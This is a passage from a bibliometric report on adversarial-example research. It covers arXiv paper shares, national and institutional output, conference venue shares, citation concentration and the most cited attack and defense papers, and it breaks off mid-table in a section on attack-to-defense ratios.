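| August 2019 to September 2025, average | About 2.4% |
| September 15 to December 31, 2025 | 1.9% |

The middle figure is an estimate based on the assumption that computer science papers increased by 20% every year, which gives about 525,000 between the two dates. Some papers on adversarial examples belong mainly to other arXiv categories, such as statistics or electrical engineering, so all three shares are slightly too high.

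The share must have been above 2.4% at some point and then fallen to 1.9%, because the average is 2.4%. This holds even if researchers were posting two papers a day in 2019, which would make the first figure 1.8%. Removing Waseda's mistaken entries would make the recent drop larger.

The best guess for the peak in adversarial example research is the early 2020s, but the data don't show exactly when it occurred. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that research on AI safety, including robustness, grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. AI research as a whole grew by 121%, as did computer vision, where much of the work on adversarial examples began. Adversarial example papers were probably still growing as a share of AI research for most of those years.

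### AI-assisted writing and arXiv's rules

Language models make papers quicker to write, which could raise the number of papers without any increase in research. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) looked for signs of this in 10,063 computer science surveys posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024. The number of surveys rose every year, with faster growth around 2022–2023. The share with a high score for AI-generated text rose from about 3.6% in late 2022 to 6.2% at the end of 2023.

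ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so much of that first 3.6% may be false positives. In that case, detectable AI-generated text accounts for only two or three percentage points of the later figure. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and the share is almost certainly much higher now.

Surveys are also an extreme case, because writing one requires no experiments. The same paper mentions more than five reviews that appeared within about a month on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

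None of this is enough to correct the counts of adversarial example papers for AI-assisted writing. But AI-assisted writing affects all of computer science, so it can't easily explain why adversarial examples make up a smaller share of the total than before. If it inflated the 2025–26 counts, the underlying slowdown is sharper than it looks.

AI can also do some of the research itself. Waseda's entries for March 2026 include "Claudini: Autoresearch Discovers State-of-the-Art Adversarial Attack Algorithms for LLMs". If that becomes routine, the number of papers will be an even poorer measure of how many people work on the subject.

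ArXiv announced on October 31, 2025, that because of the large number of submissions, its computer science section would accept surveys and position papers only after they had passed peer review. The number of new computer science papers then fell from 13,732 in October to 11,386 in November and 10,905 in December. October was the busiest month of the year, though, so some decline was likely anyway.

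The rule can't have had much effect on the count of adversarial example papers. Only three of Waseda's 226 titles for August 2026 include the word "survey". If the rule had kept out ten more surveys, the month's total would be about 4% too low.

### Growth by country

Toner and Acharya found that American papers on robustness clearly outnumbered Chinese ones, and that both grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020. ETO found that Chinese papers outnumbered American ones from 2019 to 2024. Its figures cover adversarial machine learning as a whole, and an article with authors in two countries counts toward both countries' totals.

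| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 35.0 |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 39.8 |
| South Korea | 930 | 64% | 25.5 |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 30.6 |
| Canada | 867 | 42% | 26.7 |
| Japan | 710 | 12% | 20.7 |
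| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 44.9 |

The two findings are compatible if China overtook the United States after 2019. ETO's totals and growth rates allow a rough reconstruction, assuming that each country's output changed by the same amount every year:

| Country | Estimated articles in 2019 | Estimated articles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,060 | 960 |
| China | 980 | 2,010 |
| India | 220 | 1,070 |

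These estimates put the United States slightly ahead in 2019. By 2024, China published twice as many papers as the United States, and India had also passed it. Output may not have changed steadily between those years. American output, for example, could have risen for a few years before falling to 9% below its 2019 level.

ETO ranks China first even though it leaves out much of the Chinese-language work that Toner and Acharya could include. The difference in language coverage therefore doesn't explain the reversal, and ETO probably understates China's lead.

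The same method suggests that the ten countries' combined output grew by about two-thirds in five years. AI research as a whole grew by 121% in the five years to 2022, according to ETO. The periods differ and the estimate is crude, but like the arXiv data, it suggests that adversarial example research is no longer growing faster than AI research as a whole.

### Citations by country

American articles average 43.3 citations, Chinese articles 25.9 and Indian articles 11.7. Part of the gap arises because older articles have had more time to collect citations. India published most of its articles recently, while American output was spread more evenly over the six years.

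ETO's figures for highly cited articles largely avoid this problem, because ETO defines these as the top 10% of each publication year and so compares articles only with others of the same age. About 14% of American articles are in this group, compared with 12% of Chinese and 5% of Indian ones. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller here than in the averages, but India's articles still do poorly.

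Smaller countries do best by this measure. About 22% of Singapore's articles and 20% of Australia's are highly cited. Saudi Arabia has 132 highly cited articles, nearly as many as Germany, although it isn't among the ten countries with the most articles overall.

China leads the United States in highly cited articles on adversarial machine learning, with 32% to 26%. In AI as a whole, the United States leads by 36% to 31%, though those figures are for 2017 to 2022. The two countries' shares of all articles are about the same in both fields.

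### Institutions and companies

Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles are Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads with 545, followed by Tsinghua University with 384 and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 355. The first and third are closely linked, so they probably share many articles. The only one of the ten outside China is Nanyang Technological University, whose 282 articles are 44% of Singapore's total.

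No American university is in the top ten, even though the United States has more than nine times as many articles as Singapore. American research must be spread over many more institutions.

The ten most active companies have published only 836 articles between them, about 2.5% of the world total. Microsoft comes first with 140, followed by Tencent with 128 and Alibaba with 125, and none of them would rank among the top ten institutions. Nvidia's 32 articles average 239 citations each, the highest average of the ten companies, though with so few articles, one or two heavily cited ones could account for it.

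## Shares of papers at machine learning, vision and security conferences

Papers on adversarial examples make up a smaller share of arXiv's computer science papers than they did a few years ago. Their share at the leading conferences is a separate measure, because it reflects what reviewers thought worth publishing. The only good count covers security conferences from 2019 to 2021. The figures for machine learning conferences are far too low, and there seem to be none for vision conferences.

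### What venue share measures

Venue share is the fraction of a conference's accepted papers that are about adversarial examples. If a conference accepts n papers and a of them are on the subject, then

venue share = a / n

The share can fall while the number of papers rises, as in this invented example:

| | All accepted papers | On adversarial examples | Venue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
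| Five years later | 2,500 | 50 | 2% |

The conference published two-thirds more papers on adversarial examples, but their share fell by a third because the conference itself grew faster.

The leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, so a topic had to grow by 29% a year to keep its share. Adversarial example papers on arXiv grew by between 24% and 37% a year over roughly the same period. Because that range includes 29%, the arXiv counts are not enough to determine whether the subject's share of papers at these conferences rose or fell.

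Venue share differs from a venue's share of the field's output, which is the fraction of all adversarial example papers that appeared at that venue. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* reports that 54% of the 1,162 attack and defense papers it found in the bibliographies of SoK papers had appeared at AI venues and 24% at security venues. These shares of output don't show that AI conferences devote more of their programs to the subject, because AI conferences publish far more papers overall. In 2021, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 4,674 papers, while the four leading security conferences accepted 644.

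### Machine learning conferences

The largest classification of machine learning papers dates from 2026 and covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, except those at NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, limited to frontier models (the most advanced ones) and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend)
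- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then sorted the 2,328 papers in the safety class into 17 areas. It labeled 298 as adversarial robustness and 286 as red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
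| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 298 papers labeled as robustness make up 0.5% of papers at these venues, but the true share for adversarial examples must be much higher. A paper could get the robustness label only if the language model had first classified it as frontier AI safety. A paper on adversarial training for small color photographs would probably have been classified under reliability or general capabilities instead, and so never considered for the robustness label.

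The 2019 count is too low. It includes nine safety papers across all 17 areas, so at most nine can be on adversarial robustness. Researchers were already posting more than one adversarial example paper a day on arXiv that year, and these three conferences were an obvious place to submit them.

Papers on adversarial examples averaged about 2.4% of arXiv's computer science papers between August 2019 and September 2025. The same share of the 55,794 papers would be about 1,300, more than four times the number labeled. This is only a guess at the shortfall, but the subject's share is probably at least as high at machine learning conferences as in computer science as a whole.

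Adding all 286 red-teaming papers would still bring the total to only 1.0%. Many of these papers involve jailbreaks, so whether they belong depends on how broadly one defines an adversarial example.

The trend is also unclear. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, passed it in 2023. The number of robustness papers still kept growing. The safety class had only 114 papers in all areas before 2023, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers came out in 2023 or later. That doesn't prove a rising share, because the conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers from 2023 on as in the previous four years.

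The classification is useful for its intended subject, frontier AI safety. Its code is public, so somebody could rerun it to check whether each paper is about adversarial examples. That would give the first proper measure of the share of such papers at machine learning conferences.

### Vision conferences

There seems to be no good count of adversarial example papers at CVPR, ICCV or ECCV. This is the most unfortunate gap, because adversarial images made the subject popular.

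Total paper counts for the conferences are easier to find. CVPR accepted 2,359 papers in 2023 (CVPR, 2023) and 22% of 13,008 submissions in 2025, according to its *Three of the Hottest Topics in Computer Vision Today* (2025). CVPR (2026) announced 4,089 accepted papers, and Paper Copilot's *ICCV 2025 Venue Overview* lists 2,698 for ICCV.

| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
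| CVPR 2023 | 9,155 | 2,359 | 25.8% |
| CVPR 2025 | 13,008 | About 2,900 | 22% |
| ICCV 2025 | 11,152 | 2,698 | 24.2% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25.4% |

CVPR's program grew by 73% from 2023 to 2026. If it had 60 papers on adversarial examples in 2023, it would have needed 104 in 2026 to keep the same share.

CVPR names the areas with the most submissions, which in 2026 were image and video generation; vision, language and reasoning; multimodal learning; 3D reconstruction from several views or sensors; and medical and biological vision. Adversarial examples weren't among the largest areas in 2025 or 2026. They could still account for a few percent of the program, since a conference this size can include many areas of a hundred papers.

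CVPR also mentions "visual security" as a source of important results in 2026, but that label is too broad to show how much of the work concerns adversarial examples. One of the year's award candidates, for instance, is about membership inference, a privacy attack that involves no adversarial examples and tries to work out whether a particular item was in a model's training data.

The subject is established enough that the ICCV 2025 call for papers, reproduced in MyHuiban's *ICCV 2025*, lists "Adversarial attack and defense" alongside topics such as autonomous driving and biometrics. If authors had to pick a topic when they submitted, the organizers could quickly count the papers under that heading. An outsider would have to search the published titles, and a search for "adversarial" would also find the many vision papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs).

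### Security conferences

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the 1,549 papers in the main programs of the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They started with the sessions on machine learning, then scanned the titles and abstracts of all the other papers, and found 131 candidates. They kept 88 on attacks against machine learning systems or defenses against such attacks, and two of the researchers independently reviewed each paper.

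The 88 papers cover adversarial machine learning in the broad sense, including poisoned training data, stolen models and membership inference. But Apruzzese and colleagues also list the main type of attack for every paper, and 46 are about evasion, or adversarial examples. Counting those separately for each year gives:

| Year | Accepted papers | Adversarial machine learning | Share | Evasion only | Share |
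|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 435 | 23 | 5.3% | 13 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 470 | 24 | 5.1% | 13 | 2.8% |
| 2021 | 644 | 41 | 6.4% | 20 | 3.1% |
| All three | 1,549 | 88 | 5.7% | 46 | 3.0% |

The number of evasion papers rose by 54% in two years, but their share hardly changed because the total number of papers at the conferences grew by 48%.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe evasion as declining because its share of the adversarial machine learning papers fell from 57% to 49%. Its share of all security papers held steady, while the number of poisoning papers rose from four in 2019 to eleven in 2021. The researchers suggest that a 2020 survey of 28 companies prompted the shift, because the companies worried most about poisoning. But nine of the eleven poisoning papers appeared at USENIX Security, so the preferences of that conference's program committee could also explain it.

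USENIX Security accounts for the whole rise in the broad share in 2021. Its adversarial machine learning papers went from 8 of 157 to 24 of 246. At the other three conferences combined, the share fell from 5.1% to 4.3%.

| Conference, 2019–2021 | Accepted papers | Adversarial machine learning | Evasion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 516 | 38 (7.4%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| ACM CCS | 466 | 29 (6.2%) | 15 (3.2%) |
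| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 303 | 12 (4.0%) | 8 (2.6%) |
| NDSS | 264 | 9 (3.4%) | 5 (1.9%) |

The differences in the last column are too small to mean much. Four more evasion papers over three years would have put NDSS ahead of ACM CCS.

The overall figure of 3% is also somewhat uncertain. Six of the 46 evasion papers mainly propose a machine learning system for another task, such as detecting phishing pages, and also test it against evasion. Without these six, the share is 2.6%. At least one more paper attacks the hardware that the model runs on rather than its input. But Apruzzese and colleagues also dropped 43 candidates, including a survey of attacks on speech recognition and a paper on security classifiers with proven robustness, both of which a broader count would include. A range of 2% to 4% seems safe.

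The security conferences published much the same kind of research as the machine learning and vision conferences. Of the 88 papers, 63% ran their tests on images, though that share fell over the three years from more than 75% to about half. Audio went from neglected to prominent. In 2019 most of the relevant papers shared general sessions on machine learning security, but in 2021 the IEEE symposium had a whole session on attacks on speech recognition.

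### Security conferences since 2021

Nobody seems to have continued this count, and the conferences have changed a great deal since. NDSS accepted 87 papers in 2021 and 211 in 2025. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) lists "ML/AI/LLM Security" as the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers.

That is a big change from 2021, when Apruzzese and colleagues found only three papers on adversarial machine learning at NDSS. But the 2025 category covers the security of AI in general, and adversarial examples may be a small part of it. Ranking first also doesn't establish the topic's share, which depends on how many topics the organizers used and how evenly the papers were spread among them.

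A topic's share of accepted papers can also differ from its share of submissions:

share of accepted papers = share of submissions × (topic's acceptance rate / conference's acceptance rate)

NDSS accepted 16.1% of submissions in 2025. If, for example, 30% of submissions were about AI security and reviewers accepted 12% of those, the topic would make up about 22% of the program. NDSS (2025) reports that AI security didn't have the highest acceptance rate and attributes this to the mixed quality of submissions that popular topics often attract.

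Total submissions to NDSS rose from 694 to 1,311 in one year. Its organizers suspect that an upgrade in Chinese conference rankings brought in many more papers from China. Such a change can alter venue shares even if researchers' interests stay the same, because the new authors may work on a different mix of topics.

Data for ACM CCS are even more limited. The *Program Schedule Overview* (2025) uses 12 topic codes, three of which mention machine learning or language models. In one morning slot, two of the eight technical sessions, or a quarter, were on machine learning and security, but one slot is far too small a sample to estimate the topic's share of the whole program. The session titles also don't distinguish attacks on machine learning from its use in ordinary security work.

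### Papers outside the leading conferences

Even perfect counts for all these conferences would miss much of the field. For example, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviews 53 papers, each proposing a new attack on models that use tables of data. Five of them had appeared only as preprints on arXiv, and the other 48 were spread over 45 conferences, journals and workshops.

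| Type of venue | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | 29 | 55% |
| Journals | 14 | 26% |
| Workshops | 5 | 9% |
| Preprints only | 5 | 9% |

Only five of the ten leading machine learning, vision and security conferences appear in the review's list of venues: NeurIPS, ICML, the IEEE symposium, ACM CCS and NDSS. Together they published five or six of the 53 papers, so a count limited to the leading conferences would miss about nine in ten papers in this specialty.

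The papers are also hard to find because they are so scattered. The review's search of four large databases returned 853 papers, of which 22 qualified. The other 31 qualifying papers came from following citations and checking the first 100 results on Google Scholar.

Papers on attacks against tabular data are probably scattered across more venues than papers on attacks against images, because people who work on fraud, credit scoring and network intrusion have their own conferences and journals. Nearly all vision researchers read papers from three large conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, so a count there would capture more of the work on images than any similar count could for tables.

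## Concentration of citations on a few papers

Paper counts and venue shares give every paper equal weight, but researchers cite a few papers on adversarial examples thousands of times and many others hardly at all. Nobody seems to have measured how concentrated citations are across the whole field, but counts exist for individual papers. The highest counts belong mostly to papers that introduced attacks between 2013 and 2017, partly because anyone who proposes a defense has to test it against known attacks.

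### Two measures

The easier measure to read is the share of citations that go to the k most cited papers:

top-k share = citations to the k most cited papers / citations to all papers

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes every paper into account. Rank the n papers from least to most cited, and let x_i be the number of citations to paper i. Then

G = 2 · Σ(i · x_i) / (n · Σx_i) − (n + 1) / n

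The result is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them. Here are two invented fields, each with ten papers and 100 citations:

| | Citations to each paper | Top-1 share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 60, 20, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 60% | 0.73 |
| Field B | 60, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 60% | 0.52 |

For field A, Σ(i · x_i) is 914, so G = 1,828 / 1,000 − 1.1 = 0.73. The top-1 share is the same in both fields because it doesn't depend on how the other 40 citations are spread.

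The Gini also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on how many uncited papers are included. Removing field A's two uncited papers gives a Gini of 0.66, while adding ten more gives 0.86, even though the other papers' citations are unchanged. An unfiltered list like Carlini's would therefore have a higher Gini than a set of conference papers.

### Why citations pile up

The usual explanation is cumulative advantage, also called the Matthew effect: the more citations a paper already has, the more likely it is to get the next one. In the simplest version, a paper with c citations gets the next one with probability

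c / (all citations so far)

If papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have, a paper with 60 citations gains new ones three times as fast as a paper with 20, and the gap between them keeps widening. *Loss of sustainability in scientific work* (2022) adds that papers that gain their first citations unusually quickly tend to keep gaining more than usual. According to *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014), the advantage starts only once a paper passes a certain number of citations.

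Citations also tend to become more concentrated as a field grows. Chu and Evans studied about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in ten large fields. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received about 9% of citations and the bottom half received 44%, according to ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging*. At more than 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received almost 17% and the bottom half 20%. Chu and Evans think that researchers faced with too many papers become "cognitively overloaded", a term quoted in Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), and fall back on the well-known ones.

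### How skewed are other fields?

Citations are very unequal in almost every field, so a skewed distribution alone doesn't make a field unusual. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* (Crespo, Li and Ruiz-Castillo, 2013) compared 4.4 million articles in 22 broad fields and found that the fields' citation distributions had very similar shapes. Differences in citation habits between fields accounted for only 14% of the overall inequality.

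Several studies provide figures for comparison. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) examined papers from the same university or the same journal. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) looked at the articles of individual leading scientists. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers AI research across the sciences. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) followed computer science year by year.

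| Set of papers | Gini | Share of the most cited |
|---|---|---|
| One journal | 0.58 | Top 29% get 71% |
| Computer science, before 2017 | 0.60 | |
| Computer science, peak after 2017 | 0.69 | |
| One university or other institution | 0.67 | Top 25% get 75% |
| AI research across the sciences | At least 0.66 | Top 20% get 80% |
| One leading scientist | 0.81 | Top 10% get 71% |

The AI figure of 0.66 is calculated from the published shares of citations that went to the top fifth of papers (80%) and the top half (95%). The true value must be at least that high.

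These figures aren't fully comparable. Lu and colleagues, for example, count only the citations that papers received in a given year and leave out papers with none, which lowers the Gini coefficient. Their series is still the most useful, because its rise began in 2017, about when adversarial example research took off. If citations in that research also became more concentrated, some of that change happened across computer science.

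The Gini coefficient is also artificially low when a specialty is new. *LAND* (2026) tracked citations to datasets for neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modeled on the nervous system. Until 2015 there was only one public dataset, so the Gini was zero, and it rose quickly once there were others. There were only a few papers on adversarial examples in 2014, so a low Gini for that year would also mean little.

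The data for a proper measurement of citation concentration probably exist. Long and colleagues mapped the field using the citation links among Scopus articles, and those links would be enough to calculate a Gini coefficient. Until someone does so, lists of the most cited papers are the best evidence.

### The ten most cited papers on trustworthy AI

Toney and Probasco ranked papers by how often publications in 18 clusters on trustworthy AI had cited them by 2023. Half of the top ten are about adversarial examples:

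| Paper | Subject | Citations from the 18 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| "Why Should I Trust You?" | Explaining predictions | 4,364 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Adversarial examples | 4,139 |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Adversarial examples | 3,674 |
| Grad-CAM | Explaining predictions | 3,070 |
| Federated Machine Learning | Federated learning | 2,852 |
| Communication-Efficient Learning | Federated learning | 2,797 |
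| A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions | Explaining predictions | 2,761 |
| DeepFool | Adversarial examples | 2,739 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial examples | 2,669 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Adversarial examples | 2,288 |

The five papers on adversarial examples have 15,509 of the top ten papers' 31,353 citations, or 49%. The total excludes citations to less cited papers. The share also depends on which clusters are included. Toney and Probasco put six of the 18 clusters under adversarial attacks, though three of these are about defeating face or iris scanners with morphed or fake images.

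### Why one of the best-known papers is missing

The paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced the fast gradient sign method is not in the top ten. Its absence is strange, because Toner and Acharya found that it and the paper by Szegedy and colleagues were the two most cited in their three robustness clusters. By February 2022 it had more than 6,000 citations. Some must have come from other areas, since the three clusters contained only 6,154 papers and not all can have cited it. Even so, 2,289 citations from the 18 clusters would have put it on the list.

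The likely reason is the keyword filter that Toney and Probasco used to find their clusters. The filter has 13 terms and their variants, such as "robustness", "explainable" and "trust". All ten papers on the list match at least one term, but the title and abstract of Goodfellow and colleagues' paper match none. The closest words in them are "explaining" and "explanation", not "explainable".

Szegedy and colleagues qualified by a narrow margin. Their only match is "interpretable", which appears in their abstract as part of the word "uninterpretable".

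Toney and Probasco don't say that they applied the filter to the cited papers, but they refer to citations from "other" keyword publications, which implies that they did. A filter would also explain why the top ten includes no general-purpose image networks, even though experiments in these clusters use such networks constantly. A database error is possible but would explain only the one missing paper.

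Restoring the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues would push out the tenth-place paper by Kurakin and colleagues, so half the list would still be about adversarial examples. But the list would no longer be limited to papers with the keywords, and general-purpose papers without them might then displace several others.

### How Carlini and Wagner reached first place

Konrad Rieck, a security researcher, ranked papers from the leading security conferences by Google Scholar citations. A 1993 cryptography paper was first in June 2018, according to Boing Boing's *Ranking the most influential computer security papers ever published* (2018). By August 2022, Carlini ranked his paper with Wagner sixth among all papers from computer security conferences. That paper was first in Rieck's *Top-100 Security Papers* in autumn 2024 and in his *Influential Security Papers* in mid-2025.

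The two later rankings can be used to test whether cumulative advantage alone explains the concentration. If it did, the citation counts of the most cited papers would all grow by about the same percentage.

| Paper, with conference year | Autumn 2024 | Mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 9,843 | 11,403 | 16% |
| Deep Learning with Differential Privacy (2016) | 6,670 | 8,259 | 24% |
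| Attribute-based encryption (2006) | 7,187 | 7,289 | 1% |
| Random Oracles are Practical (1993) | 6,614 | 6,912 | 5% |
| Tor (2004) | 6,104 | 6,666 | 9% |

An early lead in citations helps a paper most when its field is still producing many papers. The paper on attribute-based encryption had more citations than the one on differential privacy in 2024 but gained only 102, against 1,589. Citations to the two machine learning papers grew fastest, presumably because many more people were writing about machine learning.

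Carlini and Wagner's paper also gained citations at a faster rate than the average 2017 paper. Rieck reported how far each paper was above the average for its year, which implies that the average 2017 paper had about 143 citations in autumn 2024 and 157 in mid-2025, an increase of 10%. Citations of Carlini and Wagner's paper rose by 16% over the same period.

Carlini and Wagner's paper gained about 5.7 citations a day over those nine months, while researchers were posting perhaps six to eight adversarial example papers a day on arXiv. Most of those papers may have cited it, but more likely, many of the citations came from papers on other subjects or from outside arXiv.

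Rieck warned that his data may contain errors, and it contains at least one. A paper on ciphertext-policy encryption had 6,970 citations in 2024 but was missing from the 2025 top five, even though the fifth paper had only 6,666. Rieck ended the service in September 2025 because Google Scholar had begun blocking automated access.

The ranking also leaves out machine learning and vision conferences, where most of the other famous papers appeared. For two of those papers, this report gives influence ranks instead of citation counts. In March 2026 Paper Digest, a service that tracks research papers, ranked Mądry and colleagues' paper second among the most influential papers of ICLR 2018 and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' paper eleventh for CVPR 2016.

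### Do attack papers dominate?

The most cited papers mostly present attacks, but the size of the majority depends on how one classifies two or three of them. Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool, and Kurakin and colleagues are fairly clearly attack papers, and together they have 59% of the citations to the five adversarial example papers in Toney and Probasco's top ten.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al.) is harder to classify because it introduced an attack, but researchers mainly remember it for the discovery that networks fail in this way. If we count any paper that shows a model can be made to fail as an attack paper, this one qualifies, and the attack share rises to 83%.

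The remaining 17% went to the paper by Mądry and colleagues, which is the standard citation for both projected gradient descent as an attack and adversarial training as a defense. A citation count can't separate the two uses. Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced a fast attack and then trained on its output, so counts for their paper have the same problem.

Rieck's 2024 ranking allows a cleaner comparison, because it includes defenses and takes all its counts from Google Scholar. Six papers on adversarial examples had more than 1,900 citations:

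| Paper | Type | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Attack | 9,843 |
| The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings | Attack | 4,924 |
| Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning | Attack | 4,175 |
| Defensive distillation | Defense | 3,786 |
| Feature squeezing | Defense | 2,067 |
| Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames | Attack | 1,913 |

The four attacks have 78% of the citations, but nearly half of those are to Carlini and Wagner's paper. Without it, the attacks average 3,671 citations and the defenses 2,927. With only five papers left, that modest gap could easily be due to chance.

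Citations don't measure whether a method works. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016, yet eight years later the paper that introduced it had more citations than the paper on Spectre, a processor flaw, which had 3,079. Researchers still cite defensive distillation as part of the field's history or as an example of a failed defense.

### Attacks as measuring tools

Researchers also use attacks to measure robustness, and they cite the attacks they use. Carlini and Wagner wrote in their abstract that they hoped others would use their attacks as a benchmark for future defenses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented DeepFool as a way to "reliably quantify the robustness" of classifiers.

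Repeated use of the same attacks concentrates citations on a few papers. Suppose that 100 new defense papers each run the same four attacks and compare their results with three earlier defenses, spread evenly over 50. Each attack gains 100 citations, while each earlier defense gains an average of six. The attacks receive only a third more citations in total (400 against 300), but these go to four papers instead of 50. New attack papers add to the concentration because they usually compare their results with the same standard attacks.

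Papers that introduce useful methods also attract many citations elsewhere. Physics Today's *It's all too much* notes that the most cited paper in science in 2014 was a 1951 paper describing a method for measuring protein. But it adds that the most cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* aren't about methods, so the pattern isn't universal. Toney and Probasco's top ten fits the pattern well. Judging by their contents, I count at least eight of the ten papers that introduced a technique other researchers can run, including three ways of explaining a model's predictions.

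In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) explains why the attack he developed with Wagner suited this role. Many earlier attacks relied on heuristics that worked on undefended networks but were hard to adapt to defended ones. Their attack used gradient descent, which was easier to adapt, and covered all the common ways of measuring the size of a change to an input. Their paper also specified details that others had left vague, such as whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

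Some of the citations have little to do with measurement. Carlini and Wagner spent about the first third of the paper describing existing work, and people still read it as an introduction to the field. Carlini regrets that the paper makes the field appear to begin in 2014, and admits he hadn't read the earlier research. Many later papers can repeat an omission in a widely cited introduction.

Nicholas Carlini attributes most of the success of "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" to luck and timing. In 2016 there were still plenty of easy ideas to write down, and deep learning had just become popular. Carlini and Wagner had planned to send the paper to a workshop but submitted it to a European security conference, where reviewers found "no real insights" and rejected it.

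Carlini and Wagner's paper gained about 2,100 citations a year in 2024–25, compared with an average of about 1,200 a year before that, even though projected gradient descent had come along as a better tool. Carlini thinks projected gradient descent deserved to replace his attack because it is simpler, and adds that having a name helped. The rise in citations suggests that researchers do not cite the paper only as a tool. Growth in the field, cumulative advantage and the paper's use as an introduction probably all contributed.

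Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a more recent standard tool, in 2020. It runs four attacks in turn without manual tuning, so one citation can cover a whole set of tests. The keyword filter can't explain why the paper is missing from Toney and Probasco's top ten, because its title includes "reliable" and "robustness". But the paper had been out for only about three years when they published their list, so its absence is weak evidence against the pattern.

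Recent papers on jailbreaks have also gathered citations quickly. When Rieck adjusted his 2025 ranking for age, a 2024 study of jailbreak prompts came first, Carlini and Wagner second, and an automated jailbreaking method third. The 2024 study had only 699 citations, but the average security paper from that year had about eight. With averages that low, a few hundred citations can change the order, so the jailbreak papers' positions are much less stable than Carlini and Wagner's.

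Carlini himself calls citations "a terrible metric of impact". One of his examples is the paper that introduced return-oriented programming, a way of taking over a program by stringing together pieces of its own code. He considers it about 100 times more important than his own paper, but it had about a fifth as many citations (2,039) in Rieck's 2024 ranking.

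## The ratio of attack papers to defense papers

Attack papers receive most of the citations to the best-known work on adversarial examples, but they don't necessarily outnumber defense papers. The most detailed hand count, which covers AI security as a whole, has 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper, but leaving out one of the 16 reviews behind it could bring that ratio below one. Counts limited to adversarial examples are rarer and suggest that defense papers were the majority at machine learning conferences.

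The attack-to-defense ratio is

ratio = attack papers / defense papers

so a value above 1 means that a set contains more attacks than defenses.

### Zhang's count

Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University made the hand count for *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, which argues that the field rewards attacks too much. Zhang took 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy and sorted the works they cite into three groups:

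- **Attack:** the main contribution is to identify, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a vulnerability.
- **Defense:** the main contribution is to prevent, detect, mitigate or certify against such vulnerabilities.
- **Other:** surveys, benchmarks, datasets, taxonomies, and papers that fit neither side or fit both equally well.

The labels are based on each work's title and the SoK paper's description of it, or on its abstract when those were not enough. Zhang then dropped the third group and removed duplicates by matching titles. That left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

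The counts for each SoK paper, before the removal of repeats, vary enormously:

| Topic of the SoK paper | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private training data | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Membership inference on language models | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Copying networks through physical side channels | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
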